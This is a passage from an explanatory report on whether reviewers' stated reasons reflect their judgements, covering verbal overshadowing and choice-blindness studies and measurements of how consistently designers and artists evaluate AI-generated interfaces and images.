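| Straight after the video, with a delay before the line-up | −22 points | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | −25 points | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

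In the second round, describers did worse in all 22 laboratories. They were 16 percentage points less accurate on average, so describing the robber kept about one person in six from making a correct identification. In the first round, no single laboratory's result was clear enough to rule out zero effect, and the small effect emerged only when Alogna and colleagues pooled all 31.

Timing clearly matters, but the two rounds don't show why, because swapping the tasks changed both the delay between the robbery and the description and the delay between the description and the line-up. The harm may depend on describing a memory that is no longer fresh, or on choosing from the line-up soon after giving the description.

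The describers may have remembered the robber as well as the other group did, but been more cautious about choosing anyone. When they failed to choose him, they were more likely than the other group to say that he was not there, and less likely to pick someone else. In signal detection terms, describing him may have made their threshold stricter rather than lowered their sensitivity. Every line-up contained the robber, so caution could only lower their scores. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding line-ups without him to distinguish caution from poorer memory.

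Witnesses work from memory, whereas a designer can look at the poster while she explains what is wrong with it. Experiments on people's preferences are closer to her situation.

### Jams and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Seven trained tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, which publishes a teaching version of the experiment. Students who only tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of .55 according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less.

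In a second study, 243 students chose among university courses. Some analysed their reasons, others rated every attribute of every course, and the rest did neither. The first two groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the third group's. Wilson and Schooler think that rating every attribute worsened choices in a different way from analysing reasons, by making the courses seem more alike. A long checklist might affect reviewers similarly, although "expert opinion" in this study meant evaluations by other students.

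But it isn't a mistake to like a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, so instead of relying on experts, they asked whether people stayed happy with what they had chosen.

In the study, 43 female students looked at five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat perched on a rope. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters. Then the experimenter said the study was over, offered each woman a poster to take home, and left the room while she chose.

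Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster and had hung it up, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied.

### The features that are easy to name

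Wilson and colleagues think people give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, but these may not be what produced their first reaction. Someone may love a Monet without knowing why. When she tries to explain, she can say only that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject, so she lowers her opinion of the painting to match. Weeks later, when she has stopped analysing it, she sees it as she usually does.

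The women's written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster). For the art posters, the numbers were much closer (1.59 against 1.20), even though the women who gave no reasons overwhelmingly preferred the art. The opinions implied by each woman's reasons also correlated closely with her ratings (.93 on average). Wilson and colleagues assigned the women to the two groups at random, so the difference in choices is good evidence that giving reasons changed some minds. The correlation alone would not show this, because people could be finding reasons for what they already like.

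Women who gave reasons but still took an art poster were also less satisfied than women who took one without giving reasons. This fits the explanation less well, because the women who gave reasons had no obvious cause for regret. The groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance.

A designer who explains why a poster looks wrong could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it looks wrong to her because everything crowds towards the bottom, but the orange headline is easiest to name. She tells the client that the orange is too loud, comes to believe it, and changes the headline to blue without fixing the crowding.

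### Palate and vocabulary

If this account is right, describing something should do most harm to people who can perceive much more than they can say. Melcher and Schooler tested this prediction with 107 people in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996). Thirty-nine rarely or never drank red wine, 43 drank it regularly but had little or no training, and 25 worked in the wine trade or had taken several courses. Each person tasted a red wine, then spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword. Afterwards, they tasted four wines and rated how sure they were that each was the original.

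Only the untrained regular drinkers were worse at recognising the wine after describing it. Without describing it, they recognised it about as well as the experts, but they averaged only 1.9 out of 4 on a quiz about wine, compared with 3.8 for the experts and 1.1 for the non-drinkers. Describing the wine made almost no difference to the experts. The non-drinkers did somewhat better after describing it, though this could be chance.

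People who described the wine also seem to have drawn on different knowledge. Among those who did the crossword, people who drank red wine more often recognised the target better (a correlation of .40), while among those who described the wine, people who scored higher on the quiz did better (.39). Describing the wine seems to have led people to rely on their vocabulary instead of their palate, which mattered only to those whose palate was much better than their vocabulary.

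The result is fragile, however. When everyone repeated the task with a second set of wines, the harm disappeared, and the regular drinkers who had done badly after describing the first wine improved sharply. Melcher and Schooler suspect that people learn to switch between words and taste. A reviewer who judges dozens of layouts a day may have learned to do the same. The Psychologist reports that Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tried to reproduce verbal overshadowing with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers, and that their results suggest describing wines may help people tell them apart.

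The role of vocabulary is also uncertain. In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016), 24 experts remembered wines and named smells better than 24 novices, but the experts who named smells best were not the ones who remembered them best. Experts may therefore remember wines well because of perceptual learning, and naming smells may be a separate skill.

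Training may have protected people in the poster study too. Among women who had taken few art courses, the average rating for the art posters was 7.4 out of 9 without reasons and 5.6 with them. Among women who had taken more courses, it was 6.3 without reasons and 6.5 with them. The groups were so small that this difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The wine and poster studies seem to disagree about beginners. Giving reasons affected the women who knew little about art, but describing wine did not harm people who never drank it. The explanation may be that nobody is a complete beginner at looking at pictures. A student who has never taken an art course has still seen thousands of pictures, so she is more like the regular drinker than the non-drinker. If so, the person in a design review whose judgement is most at risk from giving reasons is someone who has looked at layouts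 for years but never learned to talk about them.

### Reasons for choices people never made

A reason given after a choice cannot change the choice, but it may be false. In 1977, Wilson and another psychologist, Richard Nisbett, published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, whose title reverses Polanyi's slogan. The paper describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, although all four pairs were identical. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

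Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no introspective access" to their higher mental processes. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, they thought that people are aware of mental contents, such as feelings, but not of the processes behind them. On this view, a designer knows that she dislikes the poster, but she works out why much as an onlooker would, by choosing a plausible cause. She will often be right. If a photograph covers half the date, she and the onlooker will both blame the photograph. She is more likely to be wrong when the real cause is hard to notice or does not sound like a reason, as with the position of the stockings.

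The stockings experiment can also be interpreted another way. Shoppers who examined the pairs from left to right may have preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. The last pair would then have seemed best, and a shopper who praised its knit would have been giving her immediate reason correctly, even though she did not know that the order had influenced her. There was also no real difference between the stockings for shoppers to report, whereas a faulty poster does differ from a sound one.

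Other critics have attacked the general theory. According to *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years after Nisbett and Wilson made their claims in 1977 questioned what they meant by a "process" and argued that a clear test of introspection is hard to devise. Wilson admitted in 2002 that the claims had gone too far. Ben Newell and David Shanks, who helped set the standard for tests of awareness in the grammar experiments, are more sceptical still. In their 2023 book, which Dewey reviews in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, they argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied to an earlier article in which Newell and Shanks criticised this evidence, saying that they had understated it. Sher and Winkielman think the mind's architecture makes it likely that people sometimes use information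 they cannot report.

Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose, show people giving false reasons for their judgements. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps and otherwise defended the photograph they had rejected. One man explained his choice by saying that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

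Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, did the same with jam and tea in a supermarket. Their jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenter could turn a jar over and serve the jam the shopper had liked less. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

Some participants may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. That probably doesn't explain most cases, because when Johansson and colleagues later described such an experiment to people who had noticed nothing, most were confident they would have spotted the swap. A better objection is that little depended on these choices. Someone with a slight preference between two strangers' faces may soon forget it, but a designer who has argued for a layout all week would surely notice if a colleague showed her the rejected one.

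It is also unclear what participants got wrong. A man who praises the earrings in a swapped photograph is mistaken about which photograph he chose, and his reason cannot explain that choice, but he may sincerely like the earrings now. The swaps also do not prove that people's reasons for their real choices are false. However, people in the face experiment explained swapped photographs with about as much detail and certainty as the ones they had chosen, so detail and certainty are poor evidence that a reason is the true one.

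### What a reviewer's reason is worth

The reason a reviewer gives may identify a real fault in a design even if it is not what caused her judgement. Suppose a reviewer rejects the concert poster and says that the date is too close to the sponsor's logo. She may have reacted to something else, and nobody can easily find out. But anyone can test this by moving only the date and showing both versions to people who have not heard her reason. If they accept the new version and reject the old one, she has found a real fault. If they reject both, she has named the wrong fault or only one of several.

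A stated reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the work. Biederman and Shiffrar treated the shape of the bead this way, because they could test the rule on other people without having to know what Carlson was thinking.

When several reviewers give the same reason for a judgement, their agreement supports that reason less than one might expect. If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, people who have learned the same ideas about design will offer the same plausible reason, whether or not it influenced any of them. Agreement on verdicts is more informative, provided that the reviewers judged separately.

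There is also a good case for recording the verdict before asking for reasons. In the 2014 replication, describing the robber did the most harm when people did it just before choosing. The original impression also seems to survive for a while. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, discusses another of Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's experiments, in which describing did less harm when people had only a short time to recognise what they had seen. Brandimonte and colleagues take this as a sign that people reach the visual memory first and the version biased by words afterwards. Wilson and colleagues add that people who concentrate on how they feel, without explaining it, do not change their attitudes in the same way.

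None of these psychologists tested people checking layouts for faults, and the wine results suggest that training or a little practice may remove most of the danger. But asking for the verdict before the reasons takes no extra effort, so the evidence does not need to be very strong to justify it.

Wilson and colleagues point out that examining one's reasons can help when the first reaction is a prejudice. A reviewer who hates a fashionable typeface may realise, while explaining her verdict, that nothing else is wrong with the page. She should be free to change her mind, as long as the record keeps both answers. If some of the layouts contain known faults, whoever runs the review can compare her d′ before and after she gave reasons to see whether explaining helped. Reviewers who know they will be asked for reasons may start composing them while they are still looking, so it is safer to reveal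 the question only after they have given their verdict.

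## Professional designers judging AI-generated work: verdicts, comments and corrections

When two reviewers independently reach the same verdict, they are probably responding to something in the work. Researchers have recently measured how often people with design training agree when judging AI-generated screens and images. In most of these comparisons, two judges agreed only slightly more often than if each had tossed a coin. Designers may be unreliable at seeing faults, or the researchers may have asked them mostly about taste.

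### Agreement on 600 pairs of screens

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. The AI models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens from 100 written descriptions, with four screens for each description. For every pair, the judges rated one screen "better" or "much better" than the other, and they could not call a tie.

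These judgements were first published in 2025 as a dataset called DesignPref. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges as designers, but Peng and colleagues now say that some were university students who had completed at least one introductory course in interface design, and others had jobs that involved design-related tasks. Inexperience may explain some of the judges' disagreement.

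On average, two judges chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248

The judges achieved about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. Krippendorff's alpha gives the same value by comparing the disagreement among all the judges with the disagreement expected by chance: 1 − 0.376/0.5 = 0.248.

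Agreement was lower still when the judges also had to match on "better" or "much better" (38.6%, κ = 0.114). One judge called a screen "much better" once in 600 pairs, while another did so in almost 94% of them. In signal detection terms, the judges had different thresholds, so one person's "much better" may mean no more than another's "better".

Strong verdicts were still somewhat more informative on average, matching the majority's choice 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for mild ones. Both figures are inflated because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority. Twenty people choosing by coin toss would match their own majority about 59% of the time.

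Agreement also depended on the type of screen. Two judges agreed 72% of the time on forms, but only 54 to 57% of the time on terms pages, camera screens, media players and login screens. The result for login screens is surprising, because Peng and colleagues cite them as an example of a design with little room for variation. Perhaps the models rarely got a login screen badly wrong, so the judges were mostly comparing style.

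### The same taste or different tastes

An agreement rate of 62.4% could arise in different ways. Suppose all 20 judges had identical taste, but each picked the wrong screen a quarter of the time. Any two judges would both be right 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both be wrong 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so they would agree 62.5% of the time. Judges would agree equally often if a quarter of the pairs of screens included an obviously broken one that everybody rejected, and they chose at random in the other pairs.

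The number of even or nearly even votes can help to tell these cases apart. If the judges had identical taste and made occasional mistakes, about 24 of the 600 pairs should have split them 10–10 or 11–9. If a quarter of the pairs were obvious and votes on the rest were random, about 223 should have done so. Peng and colleagues found 106, which fits neither explanation. The pairs probably ranged from nearly clear cases to ones where the group had no shared preference.

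To find out why people disagreed, the researchers invited the judges back to explain their choices on those 106 pairs. Thirteen took part, and each wrote a reason for every pair, giving 1,378 rationales. Four concerns kept coming up:

- how much imagery the screen used
- whether it put readability or visual polish first
- whether it was simple or complete
- whether its colours were light or dark

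Judges often considered the same feature but preferred opposite versions. On a screen for upgrading an app, some chose the light version and others the dark one. On a Bible app, some liked the decorative pictures and others preferred a more practical layout. Judges also weighed concerns differently. Two who both liked imagery differed because one wrote more about readability and the other about polish.

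These differences were fairly stable. Peng and colleagues repeatedly split the descriptions of the screens in half and compared what each person wrote in the two halves. People's emphasis on readability or polish correlated at .92 between the halves, and their emphasis on simplicity or completeness at .84. The correlations for imagery and colour theme were lower (.68 and .53) and were based on fewer people.

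Random error would be a poor explanation for this. But someone who always writes about readability may be choosing on some other basis, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have done with the stockings. The rationales also cover only the pairs that divided the group, so they don't show how people describe a fault that everyone can see.

After writing their reasons, the judges could change their answers, and they kept 92.7% of them. Giving reasons changed people's preferences in the experiments with jams and posters, so this figure looks reassuring, but the judges could see their earlier choice while they wrote, which may have encouraged them to defend it. Nobody looked at the pairs again without giving reasons, so the study can't show whether writing caused the roughly 100 changes.

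The missing measurement is how often a judge would make the same choice twice without seeing the first answer. Peng and colleagues mention that some people changed their choice when shown repeated or similar comparisons, and suggest that a person may attend to layout at one moment and colour at the next. A consistency figure like the one for radiologists who saw mammograms twice would help separate stable taste from momentary shifts in attention.

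### What a panel can tell that one designer cannot

Weak agreement between individuals does not make a panel useless. If judges differ partly at random, averaging their verdicts cancels some of the differences. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well the averages of one panel would correlate with those of another panel of the same size:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the reliability of a single judge. With r at about 0.25, as for the app screens, a panel of five would have a reliability of about 0.63 and a panel of 20 about 0.87. Similarly, the 39 radiologists' averaged ratings were very stable, although their individual ratings were not.

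Developers can therefore use designers to compare AI systems even when the designers often disagree. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers from five disciplines made 1,019 blind comparisons of AI-generated work for 185 tasks, saying which set of work they would hand to the client. They chose the Design Anything system over Codex in 70% of their comparisons of the two. When they compared it with JarvisHub, they chose Design Anything in 51% of cases and JarvisHub in 37%, and the other 12% were ties.

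Allowing ties is sensible, because a designer who sees no difference doesn't have to guess. But the result is an average over many tasks, with only about five or six judgements per task, spread over several systems. It is therefore much better evidence about which system designers usually prefer than about whether a particular piece of work is sound, which is what someone checking a poster before printing needs to know.

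### Asking about one quality at a time

Designers who disagree about which poster is better overall might still agree about which has better typography. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking about nine criteria separately. Ten professional designers with 4 to 10 years of experience worked in two panels of five, one judging style and the other judging how well each image followed a written description. For each criterion, the researchers used 80 briefs for things such as flyers, logos and social media posts, and four AI models each produced one image per brief. The designers compared the four images in pairs, which gave each designer's ranking from best to worst.

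The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between two rankings. Four images make six pairs. If one designer ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Because chance agreement on each pair is 50%, an average tau is directly comparable with the kappa of 0.248 for app screens.

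| What the designers judged | Panel | Average tau | Pairs two designers ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the requested text appeared correctly | Description | 0.224 | 61% |
| Spatial accuracy | Description | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Description | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Style | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Style | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colour accuracy | Description | 0.144 | 57% |
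| Visual hierarchy | Style | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | Style | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | Style | 0.103 | 55% |

Agreement was significantly above chance on every criterion, but splitting the overall verdict into separate criteria did not produce strong agreement on most of them. Zhu and colleagues note that typography and spatial accuracy gave about twice as strong a signal as colour harmony, and suggest that typography and layout have clearer rules.

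The two typography scores make that explanation doubtful. The high score is for whether the words in the brief appeared, correctly spelled and as instructed. The low score is for the choice of font, spacing, sizes and alignment, which is what most designers would mean by typography. Agreement on that was barely better than on colour harmony. A better explanation is that the brief supplied a standard for the text and the layout. This doesn't explain everything, because the brief also said which colours to use, yet agreement on colour accuracy was no better than on mood. Perhaps several of the models usually got the colours right, leaving the designers little to rank. The panels and the briefs also differed between criteria, so small gaps in the table mean little.

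For comparison, the researchers applied the same calculation to other people's rankings and found an average tau of 0.144 for sushi, 0.216 for films and 0.302 for AI-generated images in a photographic style. So designers agree about most qualities of a design about as much as ordinary people agree about sushi. However, agreement also depends on how much the items differ. Ten designers would presumably agree more if one of the four images were much worse than the others.

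Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers share a weak common preference obscured by individual noise, rather than belonging to rival schools of taste. Their evidence is that majority preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) less often than random rankings would be. Random rankings would produce such a circle for 21% of briefs, while the rates for the nine criteria were between 6% and 15%.

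This argument is too strong. Suppose three of the five designers always prefer plain posters and the other two always prefer ornate ones. The three win every vote, so the majority's preferences never form a cycle, even though the group has two distinct tastes. The low rates are evidence against purely random judgement, but they don't show whether the remaining disagreement is noise or taste. Peng and colleagues' rationales suggest that at least some of it is taste.

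If a computer program could predict designers' choices, it would be a kind of rule, even if nobody could read it, and so would be evidence against the idea that no rule could capture their judgement. The nine ready-made programs that Zhu and colleagues tested matched the panel's majority on at most 54.3% of pairs. A small program that they trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1%. It could not have come near 100%, because the panel had split 3–2 on 47% of the pairs, and a different five designers might well have reversed many of those decisions.

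The researchers all work for Lica World or Contra. The designers came from Contra's network for creative professionals, and the briefs came from a dataset that Lica World compiled. Both companies stand to gain if AI developers want designers' judgements as training data. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the data hold a useful signal. There is less reason to doubt the low agreement figures, since they make the data look less valuable.

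### Flagging errors

One part of Zhu and colleagues' study comes closer to error detection. For 160 of the briefs, each designer also marked every image as having no "hallucination", a minor one or a major one. A minor hallucination was an element that differed from what the brief intended but was still related to it, and a major one was something unrelated to the brief. The designers marked about 55% of images as having no hallucination, 35% as having a minor one and 10% as having a major one.

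Agreement about errors was poor. Alpha was 0.141 in the style panel and 0.165 in the description panel. Perhaps surprisingly, this was slightly lower than the same panels' agreement when ranking what they liked (about 0.19).

On more than half of the images, the designers disagreed only over whether to answer "no" or "minor". The wording of the rule makes this likely. If a brief asks for a cheerful birthday card and the model adds balloons, one designer may see a sensible detail and another a departure from the request. Designers also differed in how often they chose "major", from 3% to 26% of images.

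Differences in strictness alone can make agreement look very low. Suppose one designer marks 3 images in 100 as major cases and another marks 26, including the same 3. They never contradict each other about which of two images is worse. They agree on 77 images, but because both leave most images unmarked, they would agree on about 72.6 by chance. Kappa is therefore

(0.77 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726) ≈ 0.16

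The designers may have seen the same things but applied different thresholds, which could explain the low alphas. A few shared examples of minor and major cases might have brought their thresholds closer together. Nobody can calculate the designers' d′ without a separate record of which images departed from the brief.

These flags also leave out most design faults. A poster that includes everything the client asked for should be marked as clear even if the date is jammed against the sponsor's logo, while a beautiful poster should be flagged if it includes a dog the client didn't request.

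### Comments, sketches and corrections

Designers at work comment on screens, draw on printouts and change things, and rarely just choose between two screens. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) compared these activities at Apple. They recruited 21 designers with 2 to more than 30 years of experience and gave each designer about ten minutes with each of four methods of judging AI-generated web pages.

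The designers ranked pages by picking the better of two, and commented by typing criticisms of a single page. To sketch, they drew a box or a point on the page and attached a comment to it. They made revisions by correcting the page themselves in design software. In this report's terms, a comment offers an explanation, a sketch adds localisation, and a revision is a repair.

Six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, then compared pairs of pages and said which page in each pair was better designed. They did not know which one the designer had favoured or which method had produced the pair. The table shows how often they agreed with the designer, or with the assumption that the improved page was better.

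| What the designer did | What the judges compared | Items collected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Two AI-generated pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Commented | The original and an AI model's attempt to follow the comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketched | The original and an AI model's attempt to follow the marks and comments | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revised | The original and the designer's corrected version | 64 | 76.1% |

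The judges compared different things in different rows, so the results don't on their own show that designers convey by doing what they cannot convey in words. That conclusion would fit Polanyi's ideas and Schön's example of an architecture teacher who explained himself by drawing.

Each ranked pair showed two attempts by the same AI model. Neither was likely to be terrible, because the model had made 32 pages for each description and Wu and colleagues had kept only the eight that a scoring program rated highest. Each revised pair, by contrast, set a page beside the same page after a professional had spent about three and a half minutes improving it. Judges should prefer the improved page even if the designer had only separated two overlapping lines of text. The 76.1% figure therefore shows that the repairs usually worked, but not that a ranking by the same designer would have contained less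 knowledge about the same pair.

An AI model carried out the comments and sketches by rewriting the page's code before the judges saw the result. Wu and colleagues give "improve the information hierarchy of this screen" as an instruction the model might not have been able to follow, though a human colleague might have understood it. So the 57.3% depends on the designer's words, how well the model interpreted them and how well it changed the page.

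Sketches may have done better than comments because they showed the model where to work. The researchers' program matched each box to the code that produced that area of the page. But the designers also made more remarks per page when they could point (2.7 compared with 1.9), and the remarks were more specific, such as "make this text larger". The gap between 57.3% and 63.6% may also be due to chance. The judges gave only 695 ratings in all, and if these were spread about evenly over the four methods, a gap of six points would not be unusual. The gap between ranking and revising is much too large to be due to chance.

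In almost a quarter of the ratings of revised pairs (last column), the judge preferred the AI model's page to the designer's correction of it. Some corrections may have fixed one problem and caused another, as Alexander would have predicted. Others may have reflected the designer's taste rather than the judge's.

Wu and colleagues next used each type of feedback to train an AI model to make better pages, and the same six experts judged the results. The sketches, which tied words to places on a page, produced the best model. The revisions, which came without explanation, also improved on the original model, while the comments and rankings brought no improvement or made it slightly worse. The sketches' lead over the revisions may count against the idea that experts convey most by doing. But Wu and colleagues think the sketches did better because there were almost three times as many of them,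 181 compared with 64, which is plausible.

Peng and colleagues also compared the preferences people describe with the choices they make. Twelve new users wrote descriptions of the kind of interface they liked and made eight choices between pairs of screens. They then preferred the screens a program picked based on their choices over those an AI model picked or made based on their descriptions. Some of their choices did not match their descriptions. For example, people who said they liked minimal designs sometimes chose a denser layout when the extra information made browsing easier.

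Peng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may be partly tacit, or that choosing forces people to trade one quality against another, while describing does not. But the comparison was uneven, because the program that used the eight choices could also draw on thousands of judgements from the earlier study, while the descriptions were given to a general AI model. In a test on the earlier judges, eight choices raised the program's accuracy in predicting a person's preferences only from 61% to 62%, so most of its accuracy came from other people's judgements.

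A fair test of whether designers correct pages better by repairing them or by commenting on them would use the same faulty pages for both. Some designers would repair the pages, and others would write comments for a second designer to carry out. Judges would then compare the two corrected versions of each page. If the direct repairs were clearly better, something would have been lost when designers put their corrections into words. If the two versions were equally good, the weak results for comments at Apple probably came from the AI model that followed them.

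### Error and taste

The designers in these studies mostly judged which design was better, whereas a reviewer usually has to judge whether anything is wrong with a design. A person can be good at one of these tasks and unreliable at the other.

Two designers might compare a concert poster whose date can't be read from across the street with another that has a misaligned photograph. They may both find the two faults and agree on how to fix them, yet disagree about which poster is better because one of them cares more about legibility. Wu and colleagues note that designers who rank AI-generated pages often have to choose between two flawed options. Designers can also disagree about two sound posters without either of them missing a fault.

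Calling something an error requires a standard that doesn't depend on whether the reviewer likes the work. That standard can come from the brief, as with a misspelled name, from a measurement, as with two lines that should align, or from the people who use the design. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout page on which shoppers struggle to find the total cost. Whether shoppers can find it is a question of fact that a test with a dozen of them would largely answer. The choice between a dark and a light page is mostly a matter of taste, unless the dark version makes the text harder to read.

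Designers can agree on an error and differ over how to fix it. If the total on a checkout page is hard to find, one designer may put it in a bright colour and another may move it away from everything else. If both changes help shoppers find the total, both are correct. If researchers asked the two designers which fix was better, they would record a disagreement, even though both designers had identified the same error.

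Agreement seems to rise when errors are involved. In one of Peng and colleagues' comparisons, all the new users preferred the version of a store-finder screen with clearer navigation and stronger contrast, but they split evenly over a gallery of wallpapers. Zhu and colleagues' designers agreed most about whether the requested text had appeared correctly. Wu and colleagues' ranked pairs had been filtered to remove many obviously bad pages, and agreement on the pairs was no better than chance.

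None of this is a direct test. The pairs also differed in other ways, and people may agree because they follow the same fashion, not because they see a fault. Researchers could run a direct test by planting known faults in some designs, leaving others intact, and asking designers to find the faults. They already have a way to plant them, because Wu and colleagues used a scoring program whose makers had trained it on web pages they deliberately damaged. Researchers could then measure designers' d′ for detection and check separately whether the designers can locate, explain and repair the faults.

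Until somebody does this, the 62.4% figure is only a reason not to treat one designer's preference as a fact about the work, and doesn't measure how well designers detect errors.

### When to trust a designer's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman catalogued biases in people's judgement, and the psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced professionals make decisions. Many people saw their approaches to expert intuition as opposed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that before trusting an intuition, one should ask whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable and whether the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities.

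The expert's confidence is not on the list. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning requires immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can provide only if the task is predictable. Chick sexers had both a predictable task and this kind of feedback, since a chick's sex is fixed and they could cut open a doubtful bird on the spot.

Parts of design are regular enough for designers to learn from experience. Pale grey text on white will remain hard to read, and an O drawn to the height of an H will keep looking too small. Designers can also learn patterns that don't hold every time, just as a poker player can learn which bets tend to pay off even though she sometimes loses with a good hand. For example, a designer can learn that a clear button usually helps, even though it may not make every customer click.

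Other parts are much less regular. Whether people like a dark theme depends on the person, the product and the decade. If each of the 600 pairs of app screens had a correct answer, and the judges made their mistakes independently, 62.4% agreement would mean they were right about 75% of the time at most. More likely, many of the pairs had no correct answer to learn.

Feedback is the bigger problem, even where design is regular. The designer of the concert poster finds out within a day whether the client approves it, but she probably never learns how many people misread the date and missed the concert. Interface designers can get better feedback, because they can watch people use a screen or count how many complete a purchase. Designers in Wu and colleagues' study mentioned usability studies and engagement figures as part of their work. But these results often arrive weeks later and apply to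 the whole screen. If sales rise after a redesign that changed the colours, spacing and wording, the designer still doesn't know which change helped.

The quick, frequent feedback that designers get comes from other designers. It can train a real skill, but that skill may be predicting what colleagues will approve. This is the right skill for judging how far a layout may depart from house style, because there, as with Collins's baker, the community's acceptance is the standard. Whether shoppers can find the total doesn't depend on designers' approval, so a whole studio can be wrong about it for years without noticing.

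Peng and colleagues warn that a new model, or an update to an old one, may produce different interfaces from the same request. A reviewer who has learned where last year's model tended to go wrong may therefore not know where to look for the next one's mistakes, though her sense of whether text is legible should still apply.

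## AI-generated images: artists and untrained viewers compared

Zhu and colleagues could not score their designers' error flags because they had no independent record of which images departed from the brief. Most experiments on AI-generated images ask whether a person or a machine made each image. Researchers can score those answers because they know the source of every image, but identifying the source is not the same as noticing that something in the image is wrong.

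An AI-generated portrait may contain no errors, and a human painter can get a shadow wrong. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, people who compared pairs of artworks tended to prefer the AI-generated one, even though a separate group could identify the AI-generated one more often than chance.

People also seem to confuse whether they like a picture with whether a human made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, then named a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was similar whether the favourite was AI-generated or human-made.

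People named their favourite last, so they may have chosen it from the pictures they already believed humans had made. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with poems, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Perhaps people assume that a human made the work they enjoy. If so, they may sometimes judge a work to be machine-made largely because they dislike it.

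Someone checking a flyer before it goes to print needs to find its faults, and it hardly matters whether a person or a machine made it. Experiments on whether people can tell AI-generated images from human-made ones are useful for this job only where the signs of AI generation are also mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers.

### What artists noticed in 2024

For *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha, Passananti and colleagues collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to oil painting, and cropped out the signatures. A program wrote captions for some of these works, and five image generators used the captions to produce 350 pictures in the same styles. Each participant saw 20 images and rated them on a five-point scale from confidently human to confidently AI-generated. The researchers left out "not sure" answers and any image the participant had seen before.

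Three groups took part: 177 crowdworkers, hardly any of them artists; 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media; and 13 professional artists whom the researchers knew to be experienced at spotting AI images. The last column of the table shows d′, calculated from the two error rates.

| | Correct | AI images taken for human | Human art taken for AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
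| Crowdworkers | 59% | 41% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Professional artists | 75% | 25% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Experienced experts | 83% | 15% | 21% | 1.9 |

The artists did much better than the untrained viewers, but training may not explain the whole difference. The artists, who were volunteers, spent longer on the images and probably cared more about the answer than the untrained viewers, who were paid about two dollars for the task.

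The professional artists mostly chose "consistency" to explain how they judged the styles they found easiest. They wrote about hands, hair, eyes and lines, or about armour that should have been symmetrical but wasn't. The 13 experts also had broader complaints, for example that AI images look "too clean" and that parts of a design blend into one another.

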